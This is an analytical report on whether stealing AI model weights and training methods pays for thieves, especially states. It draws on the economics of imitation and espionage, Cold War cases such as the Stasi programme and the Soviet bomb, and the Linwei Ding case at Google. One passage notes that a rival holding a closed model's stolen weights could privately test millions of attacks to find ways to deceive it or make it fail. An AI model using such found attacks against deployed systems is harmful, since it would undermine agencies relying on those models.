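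The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* suggests that Chinese developers could get round limits on chips by distilling a stolen model into smaller ones that need fewer of them. Distilled models can keep much of the original's ability, but very small ones lose a lot of it. On a test of difficult science questions, DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5%, according to Epoch AI. A distilled model with about a twentieth as many weights scored 62.1%, and a very small one scored 33.8%.

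A shortage of chips does more to stop a thief from competing in the market than from spying or hacking. A government that hoped to run a national chatbot or automate a large share of office work would need hundreds of thousands of chips. But a military unit searching a few important programs for security flaws might manage with several hundred copies of the system, or fewer.

### Models the developer has not released

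Developers test and use new models internally before selling them, and may never sell some of them. The Cipher Brief considers these unreleased models a greater security risk than the public ones. A foreign government that wants to use a released model can open an account under a false name, or train its own model on its answers. Neither method works on an unreleased model, because no customer can query it, so the government would have to steal it. An unreleased model is also likely to be better than anything on sale. Epoch AI points out that leading companies could keep their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

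The second reason is that the model may speed up AI research. Banerjee imagines an internal model that makes its developer's research five times as fast. A country that stole it could speed up its own research too, and might overtake the leader. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model may be less valuable to steal if it doesn't speed up research.

In a filing for its share sale on 2 November 2026, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", Rijo reports. In a further amendment on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

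A thief would probably gain less than the owner from a model that can do AI research. The model needs chips to run on and more chips to test its ideas, and a thief with a tenth of the owner's compute would have to divide it between the two. The thief's advantage may also be brief, because much of it disappears if the developer puts the model on sale three months later and anyone can query it.

### Waiting for a free model

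The main argument against stealing weights is that a similar model will soon be free. Banerjee argues that stolen weights add little if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier. The gap is somewhat longer, averaging four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's general measure of capability. A government that waits for an open-weight model takes no diplomatic risk and can run it privately on its own chips, just as it would a stolen one.

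A model a few months old is usually good enough for translating intercepted messages, writing propaganda or routine programming. The Chinese military's many contracts for systems built on DeepSeek fit this view. Bengio and colleagues note that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed up to December 2025, which also fits, although a successful spy would have kept the theft secret.

But a government cannot be sure that the free model will arrive. Epoch AI reports that Meta, once a leading advocate of open weights, has wavered over publishing its newest models, and that Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases. The wait is also longer in some fields than in others. Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in October 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model for hacking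 when it came out in June, was "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. A gap can also open suddenly. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen when it tested two closed models in April 2026.

Hacking is the clearest case in which waiting for an equally good open-weight model is not good enough. Anthropic's Mythos model found more than 10,000 "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers), according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. The makers should have fixed many of them by the time such an open-weight model appears six months later. Waiting is also a problem for a thief who wants to speed up AI research, because the original model's owner spends those months building a better one.

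Suppose an American agency relies on a particular closed model, and a rival wants to learn how to deceive the model or make it fail. For this purpose, even an excellent open-weight model is no substitute for the closed model's weights. Bengio and colleagues explain that a model's flaws are harder to find from outside because the provider controls and monitors access, though attackers may find some by studying similar open-weight models. With the actual weights, the rival could test millions of attacks in private and keep the ones that worked. Those attacks would stay useful for as long as the agency kept using the model and nobody noticed the flaw, even if better models had come out since.

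## When stealing pays better than inventing

A useful AI system may still not be worth stealing. The thief might be able to develop something similar, copy the system lawfully or buy it, while theft costs money and may fail. Economists have studied most parts of this comparison since the 1960s, usually for industries such as chemicals and machinery.

### Why inventors cannot keep all the value

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated invention as the production of information, which is expensive to discover but cheap to pass on. A company that sells an idea soon loses control of it, because any buyer can reproduce it at little or no cost. If the company keeps the idea, using it still reveals part of it, and employees who leave take some of it with them. Arrow thought no legal protection could fully prevent these leaks, because it is so hard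 to say where one piece of information ends and another begins.

Society gains most from an existing idea when everyone can use it for free, but then nobody has a commercial reason to pay for the next one. Arrow concluded that private companies invest too little in research, especially basic research.

A thief benefits because copying something costs less than discovering it. The thief also avoids much of the inventor's risk, since it can wait and take only the ideas that worked.

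However, thieves share a problem that Arrow identified for buyers of information. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they don't need to pay for it. A spy who copies ten thousand files from an AI company has already paid for the operation and taken the risk, but won't know whether the files contain the important method until someone competent reads them.

### The cost of lawful imitation

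A follower can learn from the leader without stealing. In 1981 the economist Edwin Mansfield and two colleagues published the first measurements of what legal copying costs. They collected data from American companies on 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. Competitors had already copied 34 of these, and the innovating companies estimated what it would take to copy the other 14. According to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, imitators on average spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long. The costs include research, building the plant and starting to market the product.

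The cost of imitation varied widely around these averages. For about half the products, it was either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the innovator had spent. About one product in seven was no cheaper to copy than to invent, in many cases because the innovator had know-how, gained from long experience with related products, that no patent discloses. Patents were a weak barrier. The companies estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11%, and competitors copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

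These ratios are more than forty years old and describe physical products, so they are not a guide to the exact figures for AI, but they show how much a follower may save without stealing anything.

For *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), Cohen, Nelson and Walsh surveyed 1,478 American manufacturers' research laboratories in 1994. They asked each laboratory what share of its innovations each kind of protection had effectively protected.

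| Protection | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Being first to market (lead time) | 53% | 38% |
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Manufacturing capability | 46% | 43% |
| Sales and service | 43% | 31% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |

In a 1983 survey, secrecy came last among the main ways of protecting new products. But *Innovation and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2023) found that companies rated trade secrets above patents in US Census surveys from 2008 to 2015.

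Theft ends secrecy immediately and can shorten the advantage of being first, but it doesn't give the thief a company's factories, sales force or data centres. Companies that depend mainly on secrecy therefore have the most to lose.

A method of training an AI model is a process, and processes are especially hard to police. Mansfield (1984) reported in *R&D and Innovation* that American companies were more hesitant to send their processes abroad than their products. They found it much harder to tell whether a foreign company was illegally copying a process than a product. A stolen training method is similarly hard to detect when the thief uses it inside its own data centre.

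### A formula for the gain from theft

Suppose a follower would otherwise develop a technology itself, reaching the leader's level some months after the leader. A simple formula gives the average gain from trying to steal it first:

**G = p[v(L − d) + sC] − c − qS**

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the theft succeeds | 0.3 |
| v | Value of having the capability one month sooner | $200 million |
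| L | The lead | 8 months |
| d | Time needed to steal the technology and absorb it | 2 months |
| C | Cost of the follower's own development | $1,000 million |
| s | Share of that cost the theft saves | 0.5 |
| c | Cost of the operation | $50 million |
| q | Chance of being caught | 0.5 |
| S | Penalty if caught | $600 million |

With these numbers, a successful thief has the technology after two months instead of eight. Having it six months sooner is worth $1,200 million, at $200 million a month, and the thief also saves half of its $1,000 million development cost, for a total of $1,700 million. The theft has a 30% chance of success, so the expected benefit is $510 million. The operation costs $50 million, and a 50% chance of a $600 million penalty costs another $300 million on average. That leaves an expected gain of $160 million.

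The expected gain is positive even though the theft will probably fail. The gain would disappear if the chance of success fell below about 21%, or if the penalty rose above $920 million.

In this example, the time gained matters more than the money saved. The six months gained are worth $360 million on average, which is just enough to cover the $350 million in expected costs. The saving on development is worth only $150 million on average, so it would not justify the theft by itself. A shorter lead would be worth less, though it might change the other numbers too.

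Under the formula, a follower also gains less from stealing when it has a good lawful alternative. In Mansfield's study, imitation cost an average of 65% of the original development cost. If the follower could lawfully imitate the technology for that share, C would be $650 million and the gain from stealing would fall to about $108 million. If it expected to download an equally good open-weight model in the eighth month, stealing would save it no development cost, and the gain would be $10 million.

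### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats each theft as a separate event. But a spy who gets into a company's network may be able to take many secrets for little more than the cost of taking one, and getting caught can close off that route for future thefts. The formula also assumes that the benefit doesn't depend on what other followers do, although being six months early is worth less if two competitors have stolen the same thing. For model weights, it leaves out the cost of running the model.

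It also leaves out the leader's response. *Eavesdropping and Innovation* (Chen, Jungbauer and Lemus, 2022) models two companies, of which only the leader can make a breakthrough. The leader can't patent the breakthrough and doesn't know whether it is possible. Once it exists, either company can turn it into a product, and the first to do so takes the whole market. Before the research starts, the follower decides how much to spend on infiltrating the leader. If it gets in, it sees everything the leader learns, and the leader never finds out.

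The leader becomes more pessimistic the longer it works without success. In the model, it gives up when it thinks the probability that the breakthrough is possible has fallen below

**k / (ηV)**

Here k is the monthly cost of research, η is the monthly chance of success if the breakthrough is possible, and V is what the breakthrough would be worth to the leader. Spying lowers V because the leader may have to race a competitor to finish the product.

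As another invented example, suppose research costs $10 million a month and, if the breakthrough is possible, has a 10% chance of achieving it each month. The breakthrough is worth $400 million to the leader if nobody is spying and $200 million if somebody is. A leader that is sure nobody is spying continues until it thinks the probability that the breakthrough is possible is below 25%. A leader that thinks there is a 50% chance of a spy values the breakthrough at $300 million, so it gives up sooner, when that probability falls below 33%.

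The leader does less research when it expects spies, which leaves less to steal and makes spying less attractive. A bigger prize can reduce innovation. It encourages the leader to keep trying, but it also encourages the follower to spend more on spying, and the second effect can outweigh the first.

American AI developers have increased their research spending very fast even as they have complained more and more about theft, unlike the discouraged leader in this model. They might have spent even more without theft, but so far the potential reward seems to have mattered more to them than the risk of having to share it.

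Chen and colleagues also considered a follower that can look inside the leader's company only once. If it looks too early, there is probably nothing to steal, and if it looks too late, the product is already on sale. The follower does best to choose a random moment within a certain period, so that the leader can't predict it, and the leader slows its research during that period. A hidden program in the network or a well-placed employee is more useful than a single break-in because lasting access avoids this timing problem.

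In such models, better security also encourages the leader to do more research, which gives spies more to look for and offsets part of the protection. Grabiszewski and Minor (2019), in *Economic Espionage*, found that stronger counter-espionage can work as intended, but it can also backfire, so that foreigners steal more and domestic companies do less research.

### Why a state calculates differently from a company

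A company that steals risks lawsuits, fines and the arrest of its employees. A state can protect the thief by refusing to extradite suspects or enforce foreign judgments. If this protection cuts the penalty in the example from $600 million to $300 million, the gain from the theft rises from $160 million to $310 million.

A state can also share what it steals with many companies, because information costs little to copy. Suppose it gives the stolen technology to five companies, each of which would have spent $1,000 million developing it. If each saves half, the total saving is $2,500 million. The gain rises to $760 million, even if having the technology early is worth no more to five companies than to one.

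But that figure overstates the benefit of theft, because much of the saving comes from the state's own companies no longer duplicating each other's research. A government that could make them share their research would save much of the same money without stealing anything.

Sharing stolen secrets with companies is also difficult. An article in a CIA journal describes traditional economic intelligence as going only to government officials. An agency that spies for companies has to decide which of them should receive a secret, then get it to engineers who can use it. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

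States also value things that companies can't sell. A method that helps an air force or an intelligence service may earn little money, but a state can count the military benefit when it decides what a month's head start is worth. It might therefore steal a technology that no company would risk stealing.

Governments can also tolerate more failures than companies. Arrow argued that they are better able to bear risk, which is one reason they pay for military research whose costs nobody can predict. The same applies to spying. A company that attempts one theft with a 30% chance of success will probably get nothing, but a state that attempts twenty such thefts, each independent of the others, has less than one chance in a thousand of failing every time.

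Arrow also warned that protecting people from risk can make them careless, as fire insurance does. A state that keeps supplying its companies with stolen designs may weaken their incentive to do their own research.

However, a state may suffer penalties that a company would ignore. Suppose the company in the example faces the same $600 million penalty if caught, but foreign governments also impose sanctions that cost other exporters $900 million. On average, the theft still gains the company $160 million but costs the country $290 million. Such a government has reason to stop its companies from stealing on their own initiative, even if it orders some thefts itself.

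### Models of spying between states

In *Economic Espionage as Strategic Trade Policy* (1996), Whitney and Gaisford placed spying within the theory of strategic trade policy, which studies how governments help their companies win profits from foreign competitors. In *An Inquiry Into the Rationale for Economic Espionage* (1999), they concluded that the spying country typically gains, even though the target often defends itself. The spying country's companies save money and benefit from how their competitors react.

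Suppose two companies in different countries, a leader and a follower, make the same product. Its price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of units they sell. Each unit costs the leader $10 to make and the follower $40. If each company chooses the output that maximizes its profit given the other's output, the leader sells 40 units and earns $1,600, and the follower sells 10 and earns $100.

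Now the follower steals the leader's production method, so it can also make a unit for $10. Each company sells 30 units and earns $900. The follower has gained $800. If the leader had gone on selling 40 units, the follower would have gained only $525. The other $275 comes from the leader cutting its output in response to a stronger competitor.

Buyers also benefit, since the price falls from $50 to $40. Whitney and Gaisford found that espionage is generally good for consumers, and that two countries spying on each other may both be better off, because each acquires technology from the other.

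The example assumes the leader has already developed its method, but a company that expects to lose $700 of its $1,600 profit has less reason to develop the next one. Consumers then pay less for today's product but may wait longer for a better one.

Evidence from real cases points to larger losses. In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli (2026) compiled 164 publicly disclosed cases of espionage against American companies between 1995 and 2024. China was the beneficiary in 80% of them. The companies' revenue and research spending fell by roughly 40% within five years of a successful theft. Companies where the attempted theft failed showed no such decline, which is good evidence that the thefts caused the damage.

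China's gain is much harder to find. Kao and Tadepalli estimate that over ten years, exports in the affected industries fell by 40% for America and by 10% for the world as a whole. They found no evidence that China's share of the world market had grown as a result. The trade figures are less reliable than those for individual companies, because Chinese exports also rose in industries where the spying had failed. The trade figures also omit what Chinese companies gained in their home market and what the military gained. Even so, the victim's loss is a poor estimate of the thief's gain, which determines whether stealing is worthwhile.

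In Chen and colleagues' model, companies cut research because they expect spies. If fear were the main reason for the decline in research here, failed thefts should have had some effect too, since they also alert a company to the danger. The robbed companies more likely did less research because they had lost income. They also didn't become noticeably more secretive. Kao and Tadepalli found no drop in the companies' patenting with foreign inventors or in their hiring of Chinese graduates with advanced technical degrees.

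AI companies may suffer less from a comparable theft. The revenue losses were concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research, where a company may earn revenue from an established technology for years. A frontier AI developer expects to replace its best model within months.

### Why a thief needs researchers

The time a thief needs and the money it saves both depend on its own researchers, so stealing is not a pure alternative to inventing, although the formula seems to present it as one. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argued in *Absorptive Capacity* that a company's ability to use outside knowledge, its absorptive capacity, depends largely on what it already knows about the subject. That is why companies that do their own research make better use of other people's.

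The same stolen training method is therefore worth more to some thieves than to others. The table below uses the earlier numbers but varies the time needed to absorb the technology and the share of development cost saved.

| Follower | Time to steal and absorb | Development cost saved | Gain from theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very few researchers | 8 months | 0% | −$350 million |
| A modest research team | 5 months | 20% | −$110 million |
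| A strong research team | 2 months | 50% | $160 million |

The first follower gains nothing from the theft because it would have caught up anyway by the time it understood the method. A real follower with so few researchers would be much further than eight months behind, so it would have more to gain from a successful theft, but it would probably also take longer to use what it stole. The table also leaves out that a strong team is more likely to know which files to take.

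*Innovation and Learning* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1989) argues that if a company has to do research in order to learn from others, having more to learn gives it a reason to do more research. Economists had generally expected companies to do less research when competitors could easily learn from it. By Cohen and Levinthal's logic, a country with access to stolen secrets may hire more researchers to exploit them.

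Patterns of spying between countries fit this account. American University's *Blocking exports and raising tariffs is a bad defense against cyber espionage* (2025) reports that countries with overlapping advanced industries, such as aerospace or electronics, are the most likely to target each other with cyberattacks. These countries have the engineers to use what they take. But they are also direct competitors, so the pattern doesn't show whether ability or motive matters more.

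Stealing can still displace inventing, since a researcher studying a competitor's files is not working on new ideas. Cozzi (2001), in *Inventing or Spying*, modelled researchers who divide their time between the two and found that a larger skilled population makes spying relatively more attractive. One likely reason is that more researchers produce more unfinished ideas for others to find.

Theft can replace research on a single project, because a developer with a stolen training method can cancel the experiments that would have led to it. Across a whole company or country, theft and research are closer to complements, because using each stolen method takes people who could do similar research themselves. In China, the developers best equipped to use a stolen American method are also the ones most likely to develop it on their own.

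## Whether stealing technology worked before AI

The models above predict when stealing should be worthwhile, but they are hard to test because thieves seldom leave records of what they took and how they used it. East Germany is the main exception. A database from its foreign intelligence service survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck, and two economists used it to estimate what the spying was worth.

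### East Germany's spies in the West

During the Cold War, Western countries restricted sales of advanced technology to the communist bloc. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, tried to get it anyway. State companies sent the Stasi lists of what they wanted, and informants in the West, mostly engineers and other salaried employees, supplied documents and samples.

Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, measured how much this helped. Their data, described in a working paper of the same name (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017), contain 189,725 pieces of information from 2,968 informants. Each piece has a date, a source and a list of keywords, which they used to sort the information into 16 industries. For each industry in both East and West Germany, they also calculated total factor productivity, meaning how much the industry produced from a given amount of labour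 and capital.

They then tested whether the productivity gap narrowed more after larger deliveries. In the working paper, the main equation for the change in an industry's gap over three years is:

**change in gap = −0.049 × I − 0.024 × P − 0.589 × G + industry effect + year effect**

I is the number of items received over the previous three years per million euros of the industry's output. P is West Germany's lead in patent applications, also per million euros of output, and G is the gap at the start. The last two terms account for lasting differences between industries and for shocks that hit all industries at once. The gap is in logarithms, so a change of −0.05 means that West Germany's advantage shrank by about 5%.

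An increase in spying of one standard deviation, a common yardstick for a sizeable difference, was 1.4 items per million euros and narrowed the gap by about 0.07, or 7 percentage points. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022), a think tank's summary of the published version, gives 7.3 points.

The Stasi chose its targets deliberately, so it may have concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway. In that case, the original analysis would overstate the effect of spying. Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only the deliveries expected from informants already active in 1970, whose jobs could not reflect later priorities. A second method used the departure of productive informants, many of whom had probably just retired or changed jobs. Both methods gave larger effects than the original, but the differences were not statistically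 significant. Glitz and Meyersson also compared West Germany with 18 other developed countries that had received none of the material, and found no similar narrowing.

The published version estimates that East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) reports the study's estimate of the benefit as roughly 10 billion euros a year. But East Germany was so far behind that this made little difference to its overall position. Its productivity in 1989 was about 35% of the West German level, according to the working paper, and a 13.3% reduction would have lowered that to 30%. The working paper estimated a smaller effect, about 6%, after allowing for the extra research East Germany would have done instead.

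The spying was also cheap. The last head of the foreign intelligence service told a parliamentary committee that the service's yearly operating budget in the late 1980s was 17.5 million East German marks plus 13.5 million West German marks. The benefit in 1988 was worth about 7.3 billion West German marks, according to the working paper. The programme would therefore have paid for itself even if its true cost had been a hundred times the stated budget.

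Most of what the informants sent had no measurable effect. Stasi evaluators graded only 2.8% of the items they assessed as "very valuable", and these produced most of the gain. Items with low grades also seem to have helped more than items with average grades. Either the evaluators misjudged some items or the statistics are less precise than they look.

The gain also depended on how far behind the industry was, as one would expect if a thief needs absorptive capacity:

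| East Germany's position in the industry | Change in the gap for each extra item per million euros |
|---|---|
| Closest to West Germany (first quarter of cases) | −0.388 |
| Second quarter | −0.128 |
| Third quarter | −0.065 |
| Furthest behind (last quarter) | −0.032, too small to distinguish from zero |

About two-thirds of the items that the economists could match to an industry concerned computers and electronics. East Germany still fell further behind in electronics, despite its huge theft programme. West Germany's electronics industry was 4.8 times as productive as East Germany's in 1972 and 5.2 times as productive in 1989. The working paper estimates that it would have been 6.6 times as productive without the spying.

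### What spying did to East German research

Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. An extra 1.4 items per million euros of output was associated with about 0.16 fewer patent applications per million euros, half the East German average, over the next three years. Glitz and Meyersson conclude that spying displaced ordinary research.

Patents are an imperfect measure of research, though, because a factory that copies a stolen design has nothing new to patent, even if its engineers worked hard to copy it. But the historian Kristie Macrakis, who studied the Stasi's files, also concluded that East German innovation suffered as more money went into stealing. She considered the programme a failure overall, partly because secrecy clashed with the openness science needs. In the working paper's simulation, an East Germany without spies would have done more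 research of its own, but this would have made up for only about a quarter of what it lost by not spying.

Meyersson, quoted by OODA Loop, called espionage "a way to keep up" and "not a strategy to become a world leader".

The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* gives reasons for caution in applying these results today: East Germany had a planned economy and faced a trade embargo, and spies now use very different methods. The embargo probably matters most, since a country that can buy foreign machines and hire foreign experts has less need to steal. However, Glitz and Meyersson found that spying helped about as much in industries that were relatively open to imports as in those that were not.

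### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, only 49 months after the first American test. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports the discovery of a fourth Soviet spy in the American project. The best known of the spies, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, supplied a sketch of the bomb with its main dimensions and explained how to detonate it by compressing the nuclear material with ordinary explosives.

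Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of a book by the historian David Holloway, says the Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. That means spying saved roughly two to three years. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years.

In *David Holloway's Interview*, published by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Holloway explained why the Soviet Union could use the atomic bomb research it stole. Its physicists had been working on chain reactions since 1939, and by 1941 two of them had calculated how much uranium a bomb would need. When the stolen reports arrived, Igor Kurchatov, who led the project, could tell that good physicists had written them. Under pressure to finish quickly, he and his chief designer copied the American plutonium bomb.

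Even with a stolen bomb design, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium. In August 1945 it did not know where it would get enough. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people were working on the project in 1951, about half of them prospecting for uranium or mining it. Soviet scientists sent to occupied Germany found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a small town, which Kurchatov said saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Problems with plutonium production later closed another reactor for a year. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb by 1947.

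Soviet leaders also wasted some of the intelligence. A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but the country was fighting for survival and the secret police chief, Lavrentii Beria, suspected a trap. This is a worse version of the problem Arrow described, because Beria had the information and still couldn't tell what it was worth. The project became a top priority only after the United States bombed Hiroshima and showed that the weapon worked.

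Spying did not make Soviet physicists dependent on American work. Kurchatov had to hide the source of his ideas, so he proposed promising lines of research and let his colleagues investigate them independently. This was slow, but they came to understand the physics. According to Holloway, they later developed the hydrogen bomb on their own.

The Soviet Union had less success with stolen technology outside its atomic bomb project. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) notes that Soviet acquisitions often led to technical dead ends. The bomb project had first-rate scientists, almost unlimited money and a leader who made it his top priority, all of which an ordinary Soviet factory lacked.

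### Memory chips and cotton mills

In the late 1980s East Germany tried to make a one-megabit memory chip. Its informants delivered technical documents and samples, and in 1988 the government presented a working chip. But the country never managed to produce it in large numbers.

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese company founded in 2016, has done much better with a later generation of the same kind of product. In 2023 it became the first Chinese company to mass-produce chips of that generation. In December 2025, prosecutors in Seoul charged ten people, including former Samsung employees, over the transfer of Samsung's memory-chip technology to CXMT. The prosecutors said Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) developing the process, and that one engineer had copied out hundreds of its steps by hand before leaving for China. In a related case, a Seoul court had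 sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison in February 2025.

It is unclear how much CXMT owes to Samsung's secrets. The company says its technology came from Qimonda, a bankrupt German chipmaker whose documents it acquired, and it has also had generous state support. CXMT took seven years even though, if the prosecutors are right, it had two advantages that East Germany lacked. It hired engineers who had worked on the process, and it could buy most of its manufacturing equipment abroad.

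The early United States got British textile technology in much the same way. Kao and Tadepalli note that George Washington and Alexander Hamilton endorsed a programme to obtain the British industry's secrets. Britain had banned the export of textile machines and the emigration of people who knew how to build them. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, had bought American copies of British spinning machines but could not get them to work properly. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left Britain in 1789 without revealing his trade and rebuilt the machinery for Brown's firm from memory. Two decades later Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills, then worked with a mechanic back home to develop a power loom.

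The Americans copied first and invented later. By the 1850s American manufacturers were so good at making guns with specialised machines that the British government bought their equipment for its own rifle factory. Copying probably discouraged research less in America than in East Germany because skilled people came with the designs, stayed, trained others and improved the machines. American mill owners also competed with each other, which gave them a reason to improve on the original, whereas an East German state company mainly had to satisfy its planners. One success and one disappointment are too few to show which of these differences mattered.

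### Why modern weapons are hard to copy

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that advanced weapons have become so complex that copying one no longer saves time or money. Scholars of international relations have often assumed that countries that start late can catch up cheaply, because others have already paid for the research.

They compare Germany's response to HMS *Dreadnought*, Britain's new battleship, before the First World War with China's attempt to match American stealth fighters a century later. Germany built a comparable ship of its own, while China struggled despite its cyber-espionage. A follow-up article, The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), identifies jet engines and aerospace software as particular weaknesses. A one-in-a-thousand chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter.

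The second part of the argument concerns tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people have learned from experience and have not written down, or cannot. An engineer may know from long practice how a metal part will behave as it cools, without being able to put all of it in a manual. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." A country that steals the plans therefore still has to repeat much of the original trial and error.

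Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, accepted most of this in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). He thought the case was strong for very advanced systems that draw on many industries, but less clear for other military technology that spreads between countries. A cheap drone or a simple missile has fewer parts to get wrong. CNAS (2019) was less reassuring about China in general. It pointed out that China's technology was improving as fast as its economy was growing, and that China, unlike the Soviet Union, might match the United States.

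Later events give the sceptics some support. China has since built large numbers of its J-20 stealth fighter and switched from Russian engines to its own, and in December 2024 observers filmed two new Chinese stealth aircraft in flight. Outsiders can't tell how these would perform against American aircraft, or how much of the progress came from theft. But Gilli and Gilli were right to include "yet" in their article's title. A lack of tacit knowledge delayed China for years, and that delay is valuable in itself, but a country with enough engineers and money can eventually develop the knowledge it lacks.

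### Stolen weights and tacit knowledge

For Gilli and Gilli, the obstacle is turning plans into a product. A spy who steals the drawings of a jet engine still has to build the engine. Stolen model weights are already a working product, so tacit knowledge provides little protection against a thief who only wants to use the model.

The theft of silk from China is a closer parallel to AI theft than the stealth fighter is. In the sixth century, according to Glitz and Meyersson, two monks smuggled silkworm eggs into the Byzantine Empire, and silk became one of the empire's most profitable goods. The Byzantines didn't need to know how a silkworm makes silk, but they did need mulberry leaves to feed the worms and workers to tend them, just as a thief with a stolen model needs chips and electricity. The comparison fails at the next generation, because stolen weights don't produce new models the way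 silkworms produce more silkworms.

To build the next model, the thief needs know-how that the weights don't contain. Staff at a leading developer have watched many training runs go wrong, so they know which early signs of trouble matter. They also have a sense of which ideas are worth an expensive test. A thief without this experience has to gain it through its own failures, as China did with jet engines.

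Still, AI research probably leaves a fuller written record than engine-making. Developers train models by running code, and a thief's engineers could run the same code after adapting it to their own computers. Logs record which experiments failed, and staff often explain why in internal messages. Someone who stole all of this would have much more than a blueprint. The tacit knowledge they still lacked would be mostly judgement, which people can take to a rival, as Slater and the Samsung engineers did. Carter's remark therefore applies more to a state that only hacks a developer than to one that recruits its staff.

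Chinese AI developers today are much closer to the leaders than East Germany's electronics industry was, so the East German results suggest they could make good use of stolen methods. But East German factories needed time to benefit, and the effect Glitz and Meyersson measured was about a third smaller over one year than over three. Stealing a model's weights avoids most of that delay, but stealing a training method does not.

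## Insiders and hackers at AI companies

In April 2026 Toner gave the Senate examples of theft for three of the four kinds of secret. A Google employee took the company's hardware designs, and hackers took algorithmic secrets from OpenAI and training data from a supplier called Mercor. Toner had no example for the fourth kind, model weights. The public evidence doesn't show that a foreign state was behind any of the three thefts.

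### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer working on its supercomputing data centres. Between about May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*. The files described how Google joins thousands of chips into one machine for training and running large AI models. They covered Google's own AI processors, its networking cards, and the software that divides work among the chips.

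Prosecutors put the total he copied higher, at 1,255 documents, or an estimated 14,000 pages, as Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports. The trial concerned only 105 of those documents.

While still at Google, Ding was working with two Chinese companies. Around June 2022 he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a start-up, which Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) names as Rongshu. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company, Zhisuan, and telling investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Late that year he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach the international level in computing power. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned,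 he downloaded the files to his own computer.

The FBI arrested Ding in March 2024. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts, seven of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reported that the government's experts testified the documents would let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for a machine that took Google more than ten years to build. His lawyers disputed that the documents were trade secrets.

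The espionage counts depended on whom Ding had meant to benefit. Before the trial, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the counts did not require a foreign government to have sponsored the theft, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors said Ding planned to help two bodies controlled by the Chinese government, one with a supercomputer and the other with custom chips.

Timing was a problem for the prosecutors, because the evidence of these plans came from September and October 2023 and Ding had finished uploading the files in April. They replied that he'd had the plan since 2022, and that the download in December was part of the same crime. Chhabria answered that they had never told the jury the download was a theft.

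On 20 August 2026 the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and upheld the seven theft convictions. He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that Ding meant to give secrets to any official. In the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

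Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October that Ding is appealing. When Toner called him the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the espionage verdict still stood. It no longer does, so the case is outdated as proof of Chinese state espionage.

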